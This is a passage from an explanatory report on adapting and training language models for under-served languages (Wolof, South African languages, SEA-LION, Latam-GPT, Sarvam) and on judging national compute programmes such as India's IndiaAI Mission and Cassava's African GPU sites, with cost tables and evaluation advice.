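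Orange's project suggests that fine-tuning doesn't have to weaken safety. Its data included translations of two of the general instruction sets that Cao and colleagues used, yet the 8-billion-parameter model's combined safety score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. This may be because the later round of training on better and worse answers included safety examples. However, all of Orange's safety tests were in English, and Lecorvé and colleagues say the models still need testing in Wolof.

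### Test questions in the training data

When training data and test questions both come from public collections, test questions can easily end up in the training data and inflate the score, because translated instruction sets and popular tests often share sources. Orange kept Aya, a public collection with a few thousand Wolof instructions, out of its training data to use it for testing.

Choosing the best saved version of a model by its score on the test set is a subtler leak. Rimal and Rimal describe no separate validation set, and they define the error they used to choose a version as the error on the held-out test set. The effect on their results is probably small, since they chose among a few dozen saved versions of each model. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, earlier reports that LoRA equalled full fine-tuning often made the same mistake, using one set of examples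 both to pick the best version and to report the result.

If test questions have leaked into the training data, the model will usually score much higher on the test set than on new questions. Before training, staff can search the training data for each test question, its translations, and any run of about ten matching words. After training, they can write 50 new questions that nobody has put online and compare the scores. With only 50 questions, a drop from 82% to 76% could be chance, but a drop from 90% to 60% suggests a leak.

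## Building a small model, or teaching an existing one a new language

Fine-tuning changes how a model answers, but it adds little knowledge of a language. If a fine-tuned model still handles the language badly, a team can continue pretraining an existing model on text in that language, or train a small model from scratch. Teams taking either route usually run out of text before money. Continued pretraining can cost under $1,000, but Orange couldn't find enough raw Wolof text for it.

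### Collecting and cleaning text

Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026), in *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, document the work for South Africa's eleven official written languages. Their team at the University of Cape Town pooled eight public collections containing 3.46 billion words and kept 2.56 billion. The steps suit most languages:

1. **Identify the language** of each document, then of each line. Common tools often label African text as English or French, according to ITWeb Africa's *New model identifies 61 African languages for AI*, which describes CommonLingua, a free alternative. A fluent speaker should read 100 documents that the tool kept and 100 that it rejected.
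2. **Strip web-page clutter** such as menus, code and stray characters.
3. **Remove duplicates**, including near-copies. This took out 4% of the South African words.
4. **Filter** personal details, templates and text with little content. Filtering removed 23% of what was left.
5. **Pack short passages** into records of about a thousand tokens without cutting sentences.

The share of words kept after filtering is a poor measure of a collection's quality. Lombard and colleagues kept 88% of the words in WURA, a cleaned collection of African-language text, but 27% of those in Inkuba-Mono. Part of the reason must be that Inkuba-Mono also contains Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, which their pipeline discards.

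Afrikaans and English make up 84% of the tokens in the cleaned training text, while isiNdebele has about 819,000 tokens, roughly the length of a few novels. The team tried capping Afrikaans and English at a quarter of the mixture each, but the resulting model did worse, probably because it had less text overall. A model that covers eleven languages may therefore have trained on almost no text in some of them, and Lombard and colleagues tested theirs in only eight.

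Institutions often hold text that never reached the web. The developers of Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, used court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and Colombian school textbooks, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. A team should get written permission that covers both training the model and releasing it, because it can't easily remove a book from a finished model.

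### When the tokenizer splits words badly

A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed list, called its vocabulary. If the list has few pieces from a language, the tokenizer splits that language's words into single letters or fragments of letters. The table compares two tokenizers on the same text, using an 8-billion-parameter model on H100s at 25% of peak speed.

| | 2 tokens per word | 10 tokens per word |
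|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a billion words | 2 billion | 10 billion |
| Cost of one training pass | $300 | $1,480 |
| API cost per million words at $0.50 per million tokens | $1 | $5 |
| Words that fit in a 128,000-token limit | 64,000 | 12,800 |
| Time to write 200 words at 50 tokens a second | 8 seconds | 40 seconds |

The model also learns less from each page, because part of its training goes to spelling words out. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer when it adapted Nemotron 3, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* concludes that adding more Tamil or Burmese text may bring diminishing returns until the tokenizer improves.

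Extending a tokenizer takes four steps:

1. Train a new tokenizer on the cleaned text and pick the pieces that the old one lacks, perhaps the 10,000 most frequent.
2. Add a row for each piece to the model's input table, which turns tokens into numbers, and to its output table, which scores possible next tokens. If each row holds 4,096 numbers, this adds 82 million parameters, about 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model.
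3. Set each new row to the average of the rows for the old fragments it replaces. A random start would make the model treat familiar words as noise.
4. Continue pretraining, at first with only the new rows changing.

Before training, staff should convert a sample of text to tokens and back to check that nothing has changed. They should also recount the tokens per word. If the new pieces came from a narrow source such as a Bible translation, the count will fall on that source but hardly at all on ordinary messages. After training, a drop in English scores or strange output around the new words suggests that the model hasn't seen the new pieces often enough, in which case a smaller set is safer.

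### Mixing in old data to prevent forgetting

Training on new text overwrites some of what the model knew. Latam-GPT shows how much a model can lose this way. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinated the project with more than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists, according to IntelliNews. The model launched in February 2026, and its weights were released on 1 June. It is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, further pretrained on about 230 billion words, or 300 billion tokens.

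CENIA released the weights without test scores, so a language-model researcher ran the comparison in *Local Knowledge at a Price*.

| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge and reasoning, in Spanish | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 |
| School maths, in Spanish | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 |

The cultural test has 104,847 questions, so the gain of about two points is unlikely to be luck, but it is small beside the losses. Continued pretraining may not have caused all of them, because CENIA also did its own instruction tuning. If the comparison was with Meta's chat version, replacing Meta's tuning with weaker tuning may have caused some of the loss. The newer Gemma model has less than half as many parameters but leads by a wide margin on everything except local culture.

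At 25% of peak speed, the extra pretraining would take about 142,000 H100 GPU-hours, worth $388,000. A slide deck by Florez (2026) estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take 128 H200s 39 days. To finish that quickly, each chip would have to run at almost twice its 16-bit peak speed, which is the same as an H100's. At 25% of that peak, the run would take about ten months.

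Developers usually guard against forgetting by mixing the kinds of text a model was originally trained on with the new text. AI Singapore's earlier *SEA-LION* (2025) used 55% South-East Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code for a run of 200 billion tokens. The team chose this mix by running trials of 10 billion tokens each. One such trial on an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $1,500, so five would cost less than 2% of Latam-GPT's estimated bill.

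A low learning rate also helps. *SEA-LION-v4.8* used at most 0.00003 for its smaller model and 0.00001 for its larger one, far below the 0.001 that suits some LoRA jobs. The team should test every saved copy of the model on English, maths and coding questions. If those scores fall while the target language improves, the team should first try raising the share of old text. If they fall immediately and the target language doesn't improve, the learning rate is probably too high.

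Parallel text, in which each sentence appears in two languages, lets a model connect a new language to one it already knows. *OpenSeal* (2026) argues that it is a cheap way to build a regional model. AI Singapore trained its model on parallel text in both directions, Lao to English and English to Lao.

### Instruction tuning, and what SEA-LION cost

After continued pretraining, a model can complete text but may not answer questions, so it needs instruction tuning on examples of requests and good replies. AI Singapore combined ordinary examples with distillation, in which a large "teacher" model is used to train a smaller "student". The student generated answers, and the teacher, Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, provided its own predictions for each token. The team then merged the result with Nvidia's released chat models.

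| SEA-LION v4.8 | 30 billion parameters | 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active for each token | 3 billion | 12 billion |
| Tokens of continued pretraining | 150 billion | 33.5 billion |
| Continued pretraining on 32 H200s | 3,660 GPU-hours | 5,970 GPU-hours |
| Instruction tuning and distillation, about | 860 GPU-hours | 2,690 GPU-hours |
| Total at $2.74 an hour | $12,400 | $23,700 |
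| Total at $6.88 an hour | $31,100 | $59,600 |

The higher price is EconoTimes' "implied" H200 rate for late November. Neither total includes trials, staff or text collection. By the cost formula, the pretraining runs reached 21% and 11% of peak speed.

The smaller model was trained on more than four times as much text as the larger one but gained far less, so model size and distillation may matter more than the number of tokens. The larger model's Filipino score rose from 66.9 to 71.0, although the pretraining text contained no Filipino. AI Singapore credits transfer from other languages, but its instruction data did include Filipino, which probably helped too.

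### Choosing the size of a model built from scratch

DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives a first estimate of how large a model should be for its training text. A model that is too large tends to memorise the text. Lombard and colleagues had 3.8 billion tokens, enough for about 190 million parameters, and built MzansiLM with 125 million. InkubaLM, from the South African company Lelapa AI, has 400 million parameters but was trained on only 2.4 billion tokens, enough for 120 million.

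The rule is meant to give the best model for a given training budget, and it leaves out the cost of running the model afterward. A developer that expects many users, or wants a model for phones, can train a small model on far more data than the rule recommends. Hugging Face did this with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model released in July 2025 and trained on about 3,700 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Chips and time | GPU-hours |
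|---|---|---|---|---|
| MzansiLM | 125 million | 19 billion, in five passes | 4 A100s, 27 hours | 108 |
| InkubaLM | 400 million | 2.4 billion | Not published | About 6.5 for one pass on H100s |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 384 H100s, 24 days | 221,000 |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion, 2.4 billion active | 16 trillion | Not published | About 259,000 |
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion, 10 billion active | 12 trillion | Not published | About 830,000 |

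The GPU-hours for InkubaLM and the Sarvam models are estimates that assume training ran at 25% of an H100's peak speed. SmolLM3 reached about 26%, based on the figures in Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, MzansiLM would cost under $300, SmolLM3 about $606,000 and the two Sarvam models about $3 million together.

SmolLM3's development also involved many experiments and faults outside the final training run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes sudden jumps in error and a bug that quietly damaged training. SmolLM3's developers reported that it beat other models of its size and came close to slightly larger ones from Alibaba and Google. However, it officially supports only six languages, all European. A university in Addis Ababa can reuse the published recipe and code, but it would still need trillions of tokens of training data.

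Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, trained its two models entirely in India on subsidised GPUs. According to Faisal's *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (2026), it received ₹98.68 crore (about $10.8 million) in subsidies for 4,096 H100s, at a 40% discount. If the subsidy paid for exactly that discount, the compute was worth about $27 million, and the final pretraining runs used about a ninth of it, close to the shares Denain and Wu found at OpenAI and Z.ai.

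### What distillation and synthetic data add

Ordinary text shows a model one correct next word at a time, while a teacher model gives a student model a probability for every possible next word. The student also sees which alternatives are nearly right, so it can learn more from each sentence, which is useful when text is scarce. Synthetic data, which is text written by a model, can fill gaps in what the web provides, for example with worked maths solutions. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports heavy investment in synthetic data for every category of its training data.

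Distillation can also shrink a finished model. In a contest to compress InkubaLM, a Cameroonian entrant won by combining distillation with quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. The runner-up cut the model to 40 million parameters, partly by trimming its vocabulary, according to Lelapa AI's *Africa’s First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller*. Stored at four bits each, those parameters take up about 20 megabytes, less than many phone apps.

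Both methods fail where the teacher is weak. A teacher that writes poor Luganda passes on its errors, and the student's scores will still look good if the same teacher grades it. Native speakers should read a sample of the synthetic text before training and grade the student's output afterwards. Licences also need checking, because commercial providers often forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. An open-weight teacher avoids that problem if its licence permits this use.

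### What small models do well

Small models work best on one narrow task with a few thousand training examples. Lombard and colleagues fine-tuned MzansiLM on separate tasks and compared it with much larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, which they prompted instead of fine-tuning. They also compared it with AfroXLMR-large, a 550-million-parameter model of an older type that labels text but doesn't write it.

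| isiXhosa task, score out of 100 | MzansiLM, 125 million | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | AfroXLMR-large, 550 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 78.5 | 68.4 | 97.3 |
| Finding names in text | 48.4 | 8.2 | 89.9 |
| Recognising what a customer wants, 40 options | 1.0 | 34.3 | 96.9 |
| School maths problems | 2.4 | 18.8 | not tested |

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a current commercial model would do better. But an organisation that wants to route messages or tag records should still try a small labelling model first, because it is more accurate than either chat-style model here and much cheaper to run. Small models also suit translation. *AfriNLLB* (2026) offers compressed models for ten African languages, including Hausa, Lingala and Wolof.

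Older claims for small general models need checking. Lelapa AI's *InkubaLM* reports that its model beat Llama 3 8B on AfriXNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The test has three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33%. In *Lugha-Llama* (2025), InkubaLM averaged 32.9% with English prompts. Lombard and colleagues measured 34.3% for InkubaLM in isiXhosa and 34.0% for the later Llama 3.1 8B. Two models guessing at random would get similar scores.

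### Where they fail

**Factual recall.** A smaller model has less room to store facts, and it may guess when it doesn't have the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the two models −60 and −72 on a factual test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A model that answered every question and got one in five right would score −60. Larger models also guess. The same firm found in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. But a small model can answer fewer questions from memory, so it needs reference documents more.

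A model's skill at long reasoning in English may not carry over to another language. Llama 3.1 8B solved 57% of a set of school maths problems in English and 4% of the same set in isiXhosa. Translating the question into English and the answer back may help, if native speakers check that the numbers and names are still correct.

**Agent work.** An agent uses software tools over many steps, so one early mistake can ruin the job. On a hard test of command-line tasks, Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% and Sarvam 30B 2.3%, while GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model about the size of Sarvam 105B, completed 20.5%. Frontier models are much further ahead. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate.

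**Safety in local languages.** AI Singapore tested whether its models could tell culturally harmful messages from harmless ones. Zero is the score for guessing.

| Safety score | Burmese | Tamil | Indonesian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION 30B | 0 | 0 | 46.1 | 45.8 |
| SEA-LION 120B | 10.2 | 65.6 | 49.3 | 32.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B, before adaptation | 0 | 0 | 55.2 | 30.4 |

Adaptation made the larger model much safer in Tamil and slightly less safe in Indonesian, so a ministry can't assume that improving a model's language skills will also make it safer. A Burmese chat service using either model should also have a separate filter and human review.

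Newer versions may have fixed some of these problems. Sarvam released an upgrade, Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November 2026. Its average on eight conversational-agent tests rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and its score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1, according to *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026). These are Sarvam's own tests, and Sarvam warns in its documentation that nobody has audited them in banks, call centres or government offices.

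The low starting score in Indian languages is also surprising, because Sarvam had said that the first version won 90% of comparisons in those languages. It got that figure by translating 110 English prompts and using Google's Gemini 3 as the judge. The two measures differ, but a buyer who trusted the 90% figure in February would have learned in November that the model had plenty of room to improve. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* lists the upgrade at ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens until the end of 2026, so testing it on 300 of the buyer's own questions would cost almost nothing.

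### Training over distant machines

A team might not need one large cluster if it could link GPUs in several cities over the internet, but exchanging corrections to the model over those connections is slow. Suppose ten universities each own a server with eight H100s and train a 7-billion-parameter model together. Each server takes about seven seconds to process 500,000 tokens at 40% of peak speed. It then has to share a correction for every parameter, a total of 14 gigabytes, which takes 112 seconds over a connection of one gigabit a second. The GPUs would be idle 94% of the time.

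In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites average their changes. If the ten universities exchange changes only every 100 steps, and compress them to one byte per parameter, each exchange takes 56 seconds after about 12 minutes of training. They would spend about 7% of their time on exchanges and could finish the 59,000-GPU-hour run costed earlier in about 33 days.

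Developers have trained large models this way. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using up to 14 servers on three continents. The GPUs were busy 83% of the time even when training across continents. In March 2026, Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants connected over the ordinary internet. Its developers reported results close to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

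That is impressive engineering, but it took only about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what a 90-day run on all of xAI's Colossus 1 would use. Prime Intellect itself trained its later INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 H200s, starting from the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. Artificial Analysis scored INTELLECT-3 at 22 on its general index, one point below GLM-4.5-Air.

The method is more useful for pooling existing machines than for catching up with frontier developers. Each participant still needs steady power and a full GPU server, which costs about $320,000 at the earlier example price. A site with a slow connection holds up everyone else unless the software can skip it. A faulty or dishonest site can also damage the shared model, so the group should test each site's changes on held-out text before averaging them. If the model's error jumps after an exchange, the group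 can use the copy saved beforehand to check whether one site caused the damage.

### Whether small models close the divide

Syed and colleagues argue that small models, fine-tuned cheaply and run locally, are the most defensible choice for countries short of power and water. *Towards Model as a Library* (2026) adds that the people whose languages the large models handle worst often have the least reliable internet, so an online service is both worse in their language and harder for them to reach. A model on the device would help a nurse without a signal fill in a form in her own language.

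A phone can run a small model, within limits. A 3-billion-parameter model takes 1.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. The phone has to read nearly all of that for each token it writes, so one that reads 15 gigabytes a second can write at most ten tokens a second. That is five words a second with a good tokenizer and one with a bad tokenizer. Larger models need a workstation. Sarvam's upgraded 105-billion-parameter model fits on one 96-gigabyte graphics card after compression, according to 葉, so a bank or a ministry could run it but a village clinic could not.

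One argument against this approach is that adapted models still depend on large companies. SEA-LION gets its starting weights and its teacher model from Nvidia, and Latam-GPT gets its starting weights from Meta. MzansiLM and InkubaLM were trained from scratch, but neither can hold a useful conversation. SmolLM3 and Sarvam's models are capable, but training them took hundreds or thousands of H100s. Patel and Nishball counted Hugging Face, which built SmolLM3, among the GPU-poor in 2023, so developers can leave that group. Still, none of these developers built a capable general model with the hardware of an ordinary university.

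Dependence matters less for a model already on an institution's own disk. The larger problem is that an adapted model inherits the limits of its base. Latam-GPT appeared in 2026 on a base from 2024, and a newer model from Google had outscored it on general tests. *Local Knowledge at a Price* argues that Latin America's cultural text and test questions will outlast the model, because developers can use them to improve any later one. That suggests a national team should publish its cleaned corpus and tests along with the weights, which would cost little.

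Sarvam's own choices also count against the idea that small models are enough. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company announced plans in July for a model with more than a trillion parameters. In November, according to Faisal, it opened a service that hosts eight models, six of them from Chinese developers. Critics asked why a company with state support was selling foreign models, and its founders replied that the service doesn't conflict with training their own.

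## Planning and judging a national or regional compute programme

Sarvam trained its models on GPUs that private companies owned and the Indian state subsidised. A government can also build its own cluster, share one with its neighbours, pay for computing time abroad, or spend the money on data and training first. Officials designing a compute programme and outsiders judging one can ask the same eight questions. The first matters most because its answer determines the size of the rest of the programme.

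### Eight questions, in order

**What work is the compute for?** A planner can list a year's likely projects and add up the GPU-hours they need. The example below uses the earlier H100 figures and includes an allowance for trial runs.

| Work in one year | Projects | GPU-hours each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an existing model | 300 | 20 | 6,000 |
| Continue a 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining | 20 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
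| Train a 1-billion-parameter model | 5 | 5,200 | 26,000 |
| Develop a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch | 1 | 260,000 | 260,000 |

The total is 322,000 GPU-hours. A GPU that is busy 70% of the time supplies about 6,100 hours a year, so this country needs 53 GPUs, or ten if it drops the last project. Ten public services running on two GPUs each would add 20. A ministry that announces 2,000 GPUs should be able to say what the rest will be used for. Surveys that ask people what they would like to do tend to exaggerate demand, so the planner should also ask what each group used last year and who paid for it.

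Allocating compute first come, first served favours institutions that already have people to write proposals. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, made this point to Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*. He would give researchers in multilingual language processing and safety a basic allocation with little paperwork, and give startups more as they show results. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India would concentrate the GPUs on a few strong teams, because large models benefit from scale. A programme can do both on one cluster if it reserves perhaps a fifth of the hours for small requests and reviews the large ones. The Indian state of Gujarat ranks requests to its new shared GPU service by technical feasibility, available capacity, approved use and priority, according to Prokerala's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support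 AI projects* (2026). Such criteria help applicants only if the state also publishes how it weighs them and how long a decision takes.

**What do users pay?** If GPU time is free, users hold on to GPUs they don't need, and if it costs too much, the GPUs sit idle. South Korea has given startups vouchers worth up to $33,000, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. At $2.74 an hour, that buys about 12,000 H100-hours, which is plenty for fine-tuning but only a fifth of what the 7-billion-parameter training run costed earlier would need. The World Bank warns that strict eligibility rules can steer vouchers towards well-established startups and prestigious universities, and that vouchers don't relieve the chip shortage.

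A compute programme should publish quarterly counts of the GPUs installed, assigned and in use. GPUs can sit idle because suppliers haven't installed them, officials haven't assigned them, or users aren't running anything on them. Using the earlier starting figures, buying GPUs makes sense only above 62% occupancy, and at 22% each hour of use costs $7.78.

A thousand H100s need about 2.3 MW of power at a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.80. A programme should get the utility's written offer to supply it, with a date, before ordering the chips.

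**Who will run the cluster?** Five support engineers at $2,500 a month cost $150,000 a year, about what 55,000 GPU-hours rent for. A 512-GPU cluster offers 4.5 million GPU-hours a year, so the engineers cover their cost if they raise occupancy by just over one percentage point. But governments tend to fund machines more readily than salaries.

**What happens after four or five years?** Those 512 GPUs cost $20.5 million at the example price of $40,000 each, so replacing them after four years means setting aside $5.1 million a year. If the budget doesn't include this, the programme is only a four-year project, and users should know that before they build services on it.

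The contract should state who owns and controls the chips, the building and the weights of any model that users train. It should also settle who gets priority in a shortage, and whether the operator may sell the same GPU time to someone who pays more.

### The IndiaAI Mission: what providers promised and what users ran

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years, about $1.1 billion. (A crore is ten million, and the conversions here use ₹95 to the dollar.) Private companies bid to supply GPU time, and the state pays part of the cost for users it approves.

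The original target was 10,000 GPUs, and companies offered 18,693 in the first round, according to a written reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. The total passed 34,000 in May 2025 (Ministry of Electronics & IT, *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*, 2025). Syed and colleagues describe 34,381 GPUs at 14 providers as deployed. The government gave the same GPU count for July 2025 but described the GPUs as "onboarded" (Morung Express, *IndiaAI Mission*). The latest official count, from March 2026, is 38,231, according to the minister's statement (IANS, 2026).

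GPUs counted as "onboarded" may not be installed yet. After the first two rounds, companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs they had offered, and Jio Platforms and CtrlS Datacenters had installed none, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that Cyfuture had commissioned 80 of its 1,184 GPUs, while E2E Networks said all of its roughly 1,256 were available on the first day.

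Outlook Respawn (2026) cites a still larger figure of about 62,000 GPUs across the mission's "broader ecosystem", and a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. The 62,000 may include machines outside the mission. According to the website veda.ng, adding other state computing programmes, such as the AIRAWAT supercomputer, to the mission's GPUs double-counts national compute.

veda.ng also gives the most useful breakdown, which it credits to The Economic Times and a letter from IndiaAI.

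| Stage | GPUs | Share of those committed |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by providers | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| In use | 7,418 | 22% |

This agrees with Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026), which reported in March that users were running only a fifth of the GPUs. Most of the idle GPUs had not been assigned to any user. Of the assigned GPUs, 59% were in use, which is respectable for a young programme.

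**The price.** Officials usually quote ₹65 per GPU-hour, but that is an average over many kinds of chip.

| Price per GPU-hour | Rupees | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Average price to users | 65 | 0.68 |
| Official H100 price, July 2025 | 92 | 0.97 |
| Average lowest bid after three rounds | 115 | 1.21 |
| Lowest bid for an H100, about | 140 | 1.47 |
| H100 rentals worldwide, October 2026 | 260 | 2.74 |

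The two bid prices come from Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). A 40% discount on the average bid gives ₹69, so ₹65 is probably what users pay after the subsidy. The size of the subsidy is uncertain. A minister told parliament that eligible users get up to 40% off, according to Bizz Buzz, but a consultant told Singh that the scheme covers 40% to 60%.

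Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, government bodies had 78, startups and small companies 46, early-stage startups 30, and academics and researchers 27. By August there were 237 projects with a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages 39,000 GPU-hours per project, or about four and a half GPUs running for a year.

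The 9.3 million hours can't cover the whole mission. If Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore subsidy paid 40% of its bill at ₹140 an hour, the full bill covered about 17.6 million hours, or 4,096 H100s for six months. The August figure therefore probably leaves out the companies building large models. It also counts approved hours, and users may have run fewer.

**Why GPUs stand idle.** Telecom Live attributes the idle GPUs to slow installation, slow allocation and users who can't afford their share of the cost. People in the industry described other obstacles to Singh. The scheme caps some leases at seven days, which is enough for one fine-tuning job but not for a product that customers rely on. More than 60% of the startups asking for access want GPUs for inference, although training uses about 80% of the hours. Subbarao added that much of the hardware suits inference better than training large models.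 He also pointed to past outages at AIRAWAT and said running compute reliably is harder than building it.

These obstacles help explain two seemingly contradictory reports from October. On the 12th, a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" of GPUs in India. On the 25th, the newspaper's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described AI companies struggling to secure chips, memory and power. Both can be true because a startup that needs a server for a year gets little help from idle GPUs that it can lease only for a week.

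The closest thing to a public audit of the mission is a parliamentary committee's review of its budget. The mission spent ₹19.24 crore of a revised ₹173 crore in its first year, about 11%, according to ThePrint. Outlook Respawn reports that it has used about ₹400 crore so far, or 4% of its five-year budget. Spending has been low largely because use has been low. The state pays only for the hours that users run, so providers have carried the cost of idle chips.

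The government now plans to buy five years of time in advance on its next 10,000 GPUs and hand it out as people apply. If it pays the average bid of ₹115 for every GPU-hour, the purchase will come to about ₹5,000 crore ($530 million), nearly half of the mission's budget. Each used hour would cost ₹164 at 70% occupancy, but ₹523 at 22%, which is about twice the world price of an H100-hour.

Officials also plan to encourage providers to sell capacity abroad until Indian demand grows. This would reduce the waste, but providers that earn ₹140 an hour for an H100 from the mission could earn ₹260 elsewhere. Unless the contracts reserve a minimum share for Indian users, the GPUs could be unavailable when those users need them.

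**Ownership.** Private companies own the chips, and applicants keep the intellectual property in their models. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government may take a 1% to 2% stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised compute. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the subsidy of roughly $10 million.

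The government has also ordered its own AI system of "around 1.1 EFLOPS" for a state data center in Delhi. The figure comes without a number format, so it could mean about 1,100 H100s counted in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 60 B200s counted in 4-bit at Nvidia's highest quoted rate.

### Cassava in Africa: one full site and a large ambition

Cassava Technologies rents out GPUs from what it calls AI factories, and no government guarantees it a market. Its executives described the company's plans to Bannier (2026), in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, summarises Bloomberg's report on the company's search for financing, which relies on unnamed sources.

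| Item | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| More than 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town | Running, reportedly full |
| AI factory in Egypt, with Vodafone Egypt | Launched in September |
| Second South African site, in Johannesburg | Proposed, with room for 20 MW |
| 12,000 GPUs across five African sites | Plan from 2025 |
| Up to $1 billion, mostly for GPUs | In talks, with no deal |
| 40,000 GPUs by 2030 | Aspiration |

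The Egyptian site rents GPUs to government bodies and businesses, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*.

Cassava's GPUs appear to be heavily used, unlike India's. An executive at its cloud business told Bannier that the company's factories had filled sooner than expected, and Bloomberg also reported that Cape Town was full. The executive's claim comes from a company raising money, but it is plausible because Cassava bought 2,000 GPUs before promising 40,000, and its customers had already decided to pay. A full commercial site doesn't show that universities can get access. A public body that wants access for researchers would have to buy a block of hours and allocate them itself.

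Cassava's power figure is plausible. Boyd Chislett, a Cassava executive, said at a conference in Cape Town that 40,000 GPUs need over 100 MW (Tredger 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*). At 100 MW, that is 2.5 kW per GPU, close to the 2.3 kW that an H100 needs at a PUE of 1.80. On the same basis, the Johannesburg site could hold about 8,000 GPUs. A hundred megawatts is as much as the first stage of the stalled project at Olkaria in Kenya, so Cassava would have to spread the load over several countries.

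The $1 billion would not pay for another 38,000 GPUs, which would cost about $1.5 billion at $40,000 per installed GPU, and some of the money would go on fibre and data centers. Ziaad Suleman, who runs Cassava's South African business, told Bannier that the final number depends on customers and on how chips develop. It is also unclear who would have control, because the investors in the talks are from the Middle East and the United States. Any further chips for Egypt would normally need an American export licence.

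### International funds and offers, and how far they have got

Most international proposals have not yet put a GPU in front of a user.

Leaders at a summit in Kigali in April 2025 proposed the Africa AI Fund, which would put $60 billion into research, startups, infrastructure and governance. Syed and colleagues write that 49 African countries endorsed it. In February, *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, still described the fund as a proposal. The proposed amount is 60 times what Cassava, which had a running site and paying customers, was trying to raise in November.

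Governments, foundations and companies launched the Current AI fund in Paris in 2025 with an initial $400 million. It pays for public goods such as datasets and open-source tools, so it will help people who already have compute more than those who don't.

**United Nations financing.** In September 2024, 193 countries asked the UN Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to finance AI. His 2025 report outlined a Global Fund for AI, a platform for coordinating funders, and a system for matching gifts in kind with countries that need them. These are options for governments to consider, and ministries cannot yet apply to any of them for funding.

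According to *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026), the United Nations Development Programme and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, have signed a partnership on African AI whose stated priority is access to compute. To judge it, a ministry needs to know how many GPU-hours it will provide, who will supply them and by what date.

**Donated compute.** The third UN option would cover donated compute, which cloud companies already give to startups, researchers and governments as credits. The World Bank finds that these credits often go unused in developing countries because too few people can set up and run the work. Credits are also worth less than their face value, because providers value them at list price. The World Bank cites a price of $98 an hour for an Amazon machine with H100s. Such a machine has eight, so $100,000 in credits buys about 8,200 GPU-hours, which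 would cost about $22,000 at $2.74 each. List prices change, so recipients should convert any offer into GPU-hours at the current price to judge its value.

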